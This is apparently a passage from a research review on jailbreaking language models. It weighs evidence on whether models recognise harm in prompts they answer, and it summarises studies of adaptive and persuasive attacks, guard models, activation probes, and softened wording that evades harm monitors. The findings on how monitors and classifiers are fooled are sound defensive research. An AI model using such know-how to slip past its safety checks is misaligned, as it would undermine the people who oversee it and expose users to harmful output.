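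Fixed disguises hardly worked, even with nearly 47,000 attempts against each of the two models. Adaptive search worked much better, in line with the results for guard models. But persuasive rewording, which is also written in advance, did almost as well as adaptive search against Fable 5.1. A model that resists familiar disguises may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks written in advance.

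Franco distinguishes how often a model refuses from how robust it is when it answers. Fable 5 looks much safer than Opus 4.8 under adaptive search, but it gave no reply to 44% of the prompts in the two attacks that all three models faced. Among adaptive search prompts that got a reply, the two models failed at almost the same rate, so Fable 5's advantage there came mainly from not answering. Under persuasive rewording, Fable 5 remained much more robust even when it replied.

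An empty reply still protects people, because the attacker gets nothing. The adjusted rates also cover different sets of prompts, since the models did not all answer the same ones, and Fable 5 may have answered more of the ambiguous ones. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is also less even because Franco used a newer attacker model against it. Franco considers the direction of that difference reliable but not its size.

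The results also depend on how answers are scored. When Franco required all five judges to agree, the combined success rate of persuasion and search fell from 5.76% to 1.37% for Opus 4.8, from 2.72% to 0.82% for Fable 5 and from 8.19% to 4.11% for Fable 5.1. The judges saw only answers that a first scorer had flagged, so the true rates would be higher if it missed any harmful answers.

Franco treats the empty replies as refusals by the model. But a model that refuses usually writes a sentence or two saying so, so some of the empty replies may be blocks by Anthropic's classifiers. The results for cybersecurity fit this explanation. Persuasion and search succeeded on 9.24% of cybersecurity prompts against Opus 4.8, but on only 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, whose classifiers cover cybersecurity. Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation, which the launch announcement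 does not list among the classifiers' subjects. Differences in training could produce the same pattern, and the study did not record which safeguard stopped each prompt.

Anthropic could separate the two effects more easily than outsiders can, because it also releases each of these models as Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved organizations can use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the latest pair, from November, are the same underlying model. If testers sent the same harmful prompts to both, the prompts that Mythos answered and Fable blocked would show what the extra safeguards add to the model's own refusals. The share of prompts that both answered would be the joint success rate.

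## What a fooled judgment means for the argument from recognition

The argument from recognition is based on prompts researchers have already tried, but people often use it to predict how a model will handle prompts nobody has written yet. Joint attacks cast much more doubt on that prediction than on the claim about prompts already tried.

### From the prompts tried to every prompt an attacker could find

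Let *T* be the harmful prompts that researchers have shown to a judge. Let *A* be the harmful prompts that an attacker could find, with a given budget, once the judgment stands between them and an answer. The evidence has the form

for every *x* in *T*, the judge flags *x*,

but protection requires

for every *x* in *A* that the model would answer, the judge flags *x*.

Testing more prompts from the same source doesn't close this gap. If a judge flags all 1,000 prompts in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 0.3% of prompts from that source. But someone trying to fool the judge uses prompts from a different source, chosen for that particular judge. In Brown and colleagues' tests, for example, Llama-2's record went from perfect to zero once a suffix targeted its judgment as well as its refusal. This is why, as Nasr and colleagues point out, formal definitions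 of security cover all attackers within some limit on computation, not a list of known attacks.

Refusals raise a similar problem even for a single prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) argues that observing one refusal does not show how likely the model was to give a harmful reply to the same prompt.

The judge's verdict also depends on the question it is asked. To show that a model can recognize the harm in a prompt, researchers need only one question that gets the right verdict, and they can look for it after seeing the prompt. A deployed check must use the same question for every prompt, and that question has to be chosen in advance. A model might be able to recognize every harmful prompt when asked the right question about each, even if no single question works for all of them.

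### Four explanations of a wrong verdict

When a judge calls a harmful prompt harmless, missing knowledge is only one possible reason.

| Explanation | What it implies about knowledge | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge did not understand the request | The knowledge was missing or out of reach | Ask the model to restate the request plainly, and look for signs of the harm in its activations |
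| It understood, but something overrode the verdict | The knowledge was there | Look for an internal harm signal, then strengthen it and see whether the verdict changes |
| It judged a different text | The verdict tells us nothing about it | Make the other text harmful and see whether the verdict changes |
| The text was harmless or ambiguous by itself | The verdict may have been right | Have people judge the same text without knowing its origin |

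Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to separate the first two explanations. They gave two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in 19 disguises. They trained a probe to detect harm in the guards' activations on undisguised text, then applied it unchanged to the disguised versions. If the probe still detected harm but the guard answered "safe", the guard's activations had represented the harm but its answer had not reflected it.

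At first, the probe seemed to work on 17 of the 19 disguises for one guard and 12 for the other. But the harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and controlling for this left 6 and 7. Some of those readings were hardly stronger than those from disguises the guard's underlying model could not decode, and removing them left four for each guard. Finally, the researchers tested the probe only on requests it had not seen in any form. A single disguise still showed the failure in both guards, for 8 of 100 prompts in one and 7 in the other. Overridden verdicts therefore seem to exist, but weaker controls would have greatly exaggerated how common they are. The researchers did not test whether changing the signal would change the verdict, and for most ciphers they could not tell whether the guards had understood anything.

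Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, found a much larger gap between signals and verdicts. They studied pairs of records of AI agents using software tools. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent had called, which made the action unsafe in one of them. Three guards' verdict scores were no better than chance at picking out the unsafe record, while a direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same change to a tool that the agent never called, this accuracy fell almost to chance. However, they had used labeled pairs to find the direction. The result therefore shows that the guards held information that could distinguish the records in each pair, but not that they had internally classed one as unsafe.

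When a joint attack succeeds and the model gives a useful harmful answer, the model must have understood the request well enough to carry it out, though a copy asked for a quick verdict may still have missed the meaning.

Kanwat's experiments on guards are the clearest example of a judge grading the wrong text. Models may make a similar mistake when they perform harmless tasks on harmful material. Chu and colleagues found that telling models not to check for safety barely changed their behavior, which suggests that they had not been checking the material to begin with. Asking a judge which text it assessed is a poor test because its explanation may not reflect the real basis of its decision, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) warns.

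The fourth explanation often applies to agents. If a user asks an agent only to review an invoice and the agent pays it, each message may look harmless on its own. Developers may also want lenient verdicts. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a judge instructed to classify ambiguous requests as safe, to reduce false positives.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether softer wording makes a request milder. The study wrote each of 647 harmful requests in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful when judged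 against the original request, so most of the softened requests were still harmful in effect. But graders who see the original request have more information than a judge who sees only the indirect version, so some of the prompts may still have been ambiguous on their own.

### The argument as a diagnosis

As a diagnosis, the argument from recognition is only that a model had the knowledge to recognize the harm in a particular prompt it complied with. A later attack that also fools the model's harmfulness judgment uses a different prompt, so it can't refute this.

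The diagnosis has a different weakness. A verdict given in a separate context shows that the model could recognize the harm when asked, not that it did so while answering. Chowdhury and colleagues have more direct evidence for role-play attacks, because they found the harm signal in the same run in which the model complied. Refusals also returned when they applied edits calculated from other requests. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) challenges the diagnosis more broadly by attributing jailbreaks partly to a flaw in how models represent text in context, which would be harder to repair than a weak link between recognition and refusal.

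The argument from recognition may be correct without being encouraging. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, starts from the same premise, that models know the requests are bad, and adds that the training signal is clear and companies have strong reasons to fix the problem. Because jailbreaks still work, the post concludes that safety training has taught models narrow habits of refusal instead of a general rule against helping people do harm.

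One commenter replies that many jailbroken models have been deceived. The attacker tells a false story that would make helping acceptable if it were true, and the model believes it. Another objects that most jailbreaks don't work by creating false beliefs. The model's own harmfulness judgment can help show which explanation fits a given case. If the model reads the whole story in a separate context and still judges the prompt harmful, it probably wasn't deceived. If it judges the prompt harmless, deception becomes more plausible, and it seems less likely that the model recognized the harm and helped anyway.

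### The argument as a case for self-checks

A developer deciding whether to add a self-check needs to know how often the check catches prompts that the model would answer. Catching a prompt that the model would have refused adds nothing. The joint success rate depends on this conditional figure:

joint success rate = share of harmful prompts answered × share of those that the judge misses.

Karne measured both factors for four guards and for three monitors that read Gemma's activations, including a version of Latent Guard. Each monitor flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table covers the indirect versions of the requests. Its last two columns are calculated from Karne's rates, and the final one assumes that a monitor's misses are independent of whether the model answers.

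| Monitor | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests it answered | Answered and missed, of all requests | Same, if failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 39% | 32% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 24% | 22% |
| Linear probe on Gemma | 67% | 21% | 42% | 30% |
| Attention probe on Gemma | 71% | 22% | 41% | 29% |
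| Latent Guard on Gemma | 66% | 24% | 40% | 29% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that mattered, although nobody had tried to fool the monitors. Failures exceeded the rate expected if they were unrelated by 2 to 7 percentage points for the guards, but by 11 or 12 for the monitors that read Gemma's activations. Self-judgment may have the same weakness because it also depends on the answering model, but Karne did not test this directly by asking Gemma for a verdict.

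Softer wording seems to weaken refusal and recognition together. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer form, its internal harm signal was much lower for the softer version than for the blunt one. Qwen3Guard's signal also fell. When Karne added the average internal difference between indirect and blunt wording to Qwen3Guard's activations, the share of answered requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, with no change to the text. A difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The guard was apparently treating bluntness as evidence of harm. A correct verdict on a blunt request may therefore reflect its wording as well as its content, which weakens the second premise of the argument from recognition.

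Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading harm from the activations of 15 open-weight models. They wanted to know whether a reading reflects the prompt itself or only the model's plan to refuse it. For two models *A* and *B*, they took the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let *π*_AB be the probability that *A*'s harm score is higher for a prompt *A* refused than for one it answered, and define *π*_BA in the same way for *B*. Their statistic is

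Π = *π*_AB + *π*_BA − 1.

If both models assign the same scores, Π is 0, because *B* answered every prompt that *A* refused. A positive value means that each model's score follows its own decisions. For Latent Guard, the typical value was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the answer. This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal separately.

But the more independent signal was also the weaker detector. On 2,248 reworded requests, the models typically refused 32% of the harmful ones. With its threshold set to give as many false alarms as refusal did, Latent Guard caught 23% when read at the end of the request and 44% when read just before the answer. Every reading that clearly beat refusal followed the model's own decision. Part of the gain came from replies that declined or hedged in words the refusal count missed. In an audit of 135 harmful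 requests counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

These results cast doubt on replacing refusal with internal readings, but they don't show that a second check is useless. Two checks that each catch 32% of harmful prompts can still catch different ones. For requests with persuasive framing, refusal caught only 4.7%, while some readings at the end of the request caught up to 26%. Asking for a verdict might also work better than reading activations. A commercial classifier that compared each prompt with a written definition of harm did better than both the readings and the refusals.

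### How much a higher cost is worth

A self-check can be useful even if attackers can beat it. A commenter on the LessWrong post compares a jailbreak to a password, because some input always gets through and security depends on making that input hard enough to find. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can provide security by requiring a lot of computation to break, but they distinguish the enormous amount needed to break good cryptography from a few days of computing time. A defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day is not secure in the way good cryptography is.

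How much the extra effort matters depends on the attacker's situation. If a self-check cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 1%, and attempts are independent, the expected number of attempts needed for one success rises from 10 to 100. When the model runs on a company's servers, the extra failures give the company more chances to notice the attacker and close the account. An attacker who has the model's weights can practice in private, where failures only use computing time. If the resulting jailbreak works on many requests, or the attacker shares it, the effort per harmful answer may become very small. Self-checks are therefore most useful when attackers can't practice offline and the developer can quickly block the jailbreaks they find.

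### Whether understanding is more robust than refusal

A model's understanding may be more robust than its refusal because it needs to understand text for almost everything it does, while developers add refusal later. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose that recognizing harm and acting on it depend on separate parts of a model's internal representation, which become independent in the deeper layers. If so, an attacker can suppress refusal without changing what the model understands. Fooling the model's harmfulness judgment is harder, because the attacker has to hide a request's meaning from the judge but leave it clear enough for the same model to answer. The failed evasion attempts in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* fit this view.

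The opposing argument is that a judge cannot detect harm directly. Like any neural classifier, it combines features of the text into a score, and some of those features are only correlated with harm, so an attacker can change them without changing the request. Bluntness appears to be one such feature. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases separated harmful from harmless rewordings better than Latent Guard did in all 15 models. Some attacks in *HARC* also weakened a model's harm signal and still got answers.

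The disagreement depends on whether the judgment uses the same features that the model needs to write a useful answer. If it does, fooling the judgment will tend to spoil the answer. If it relies on other features, an attacker may be able to fool it without making the answer much less useful. Showing that two internal signals are separate doesn't settle the question, because both can still be easy to change. For small models and simple internal readings, the evidence favors the second possibility. That evidence is much less informative about a highly capable model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

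### The argument as a forecast

The forecast that more capable models will become robust is the strongest of the three claims. For it to hold, models would have to get better with scale at recognizing harm in the prompts that attackers optimize to evade that recognition, and they would have to act on what they recognize. If developers train a model to refuse whatever it judges harmful, its refusals will have the same weaknesses as its judgment.

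The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* reports that larger models are not inherently more robust and that trends with size are often weak or inconsistent. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, Latent Guard fell furthest behind refusal in the models that refused best, so stronger refusals did not come with an equally strong internal harm signal. One LessWrong commenter expects a superintelligent model to see through the crude stories that fool current models, but notes that people fall for cons despite being intelligent.

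Attackers will also have better models to help them search for attacks. A judge could improve every year on a fixed set of prompts and still become no harder to fool in practice. To support the forecast, joint success rates would have to fall as models grow, without a rise in false positives, even against attackers who use the best tools available at the time.

Some improvement doesn't depend on scale. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in several wordings. The retrained guard detected 89% of the indirect harmful requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, and flagged only 1.1% of harmless requests in indirect wording. The same model could evidently learn to recognize harm it had been missing. However, its false alarm rate on harmless requests containing violent or criminal words rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. The tests used fixed prompts, so they don't show how well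 the retrained guard would do against someone optimizing prompts to fool it.
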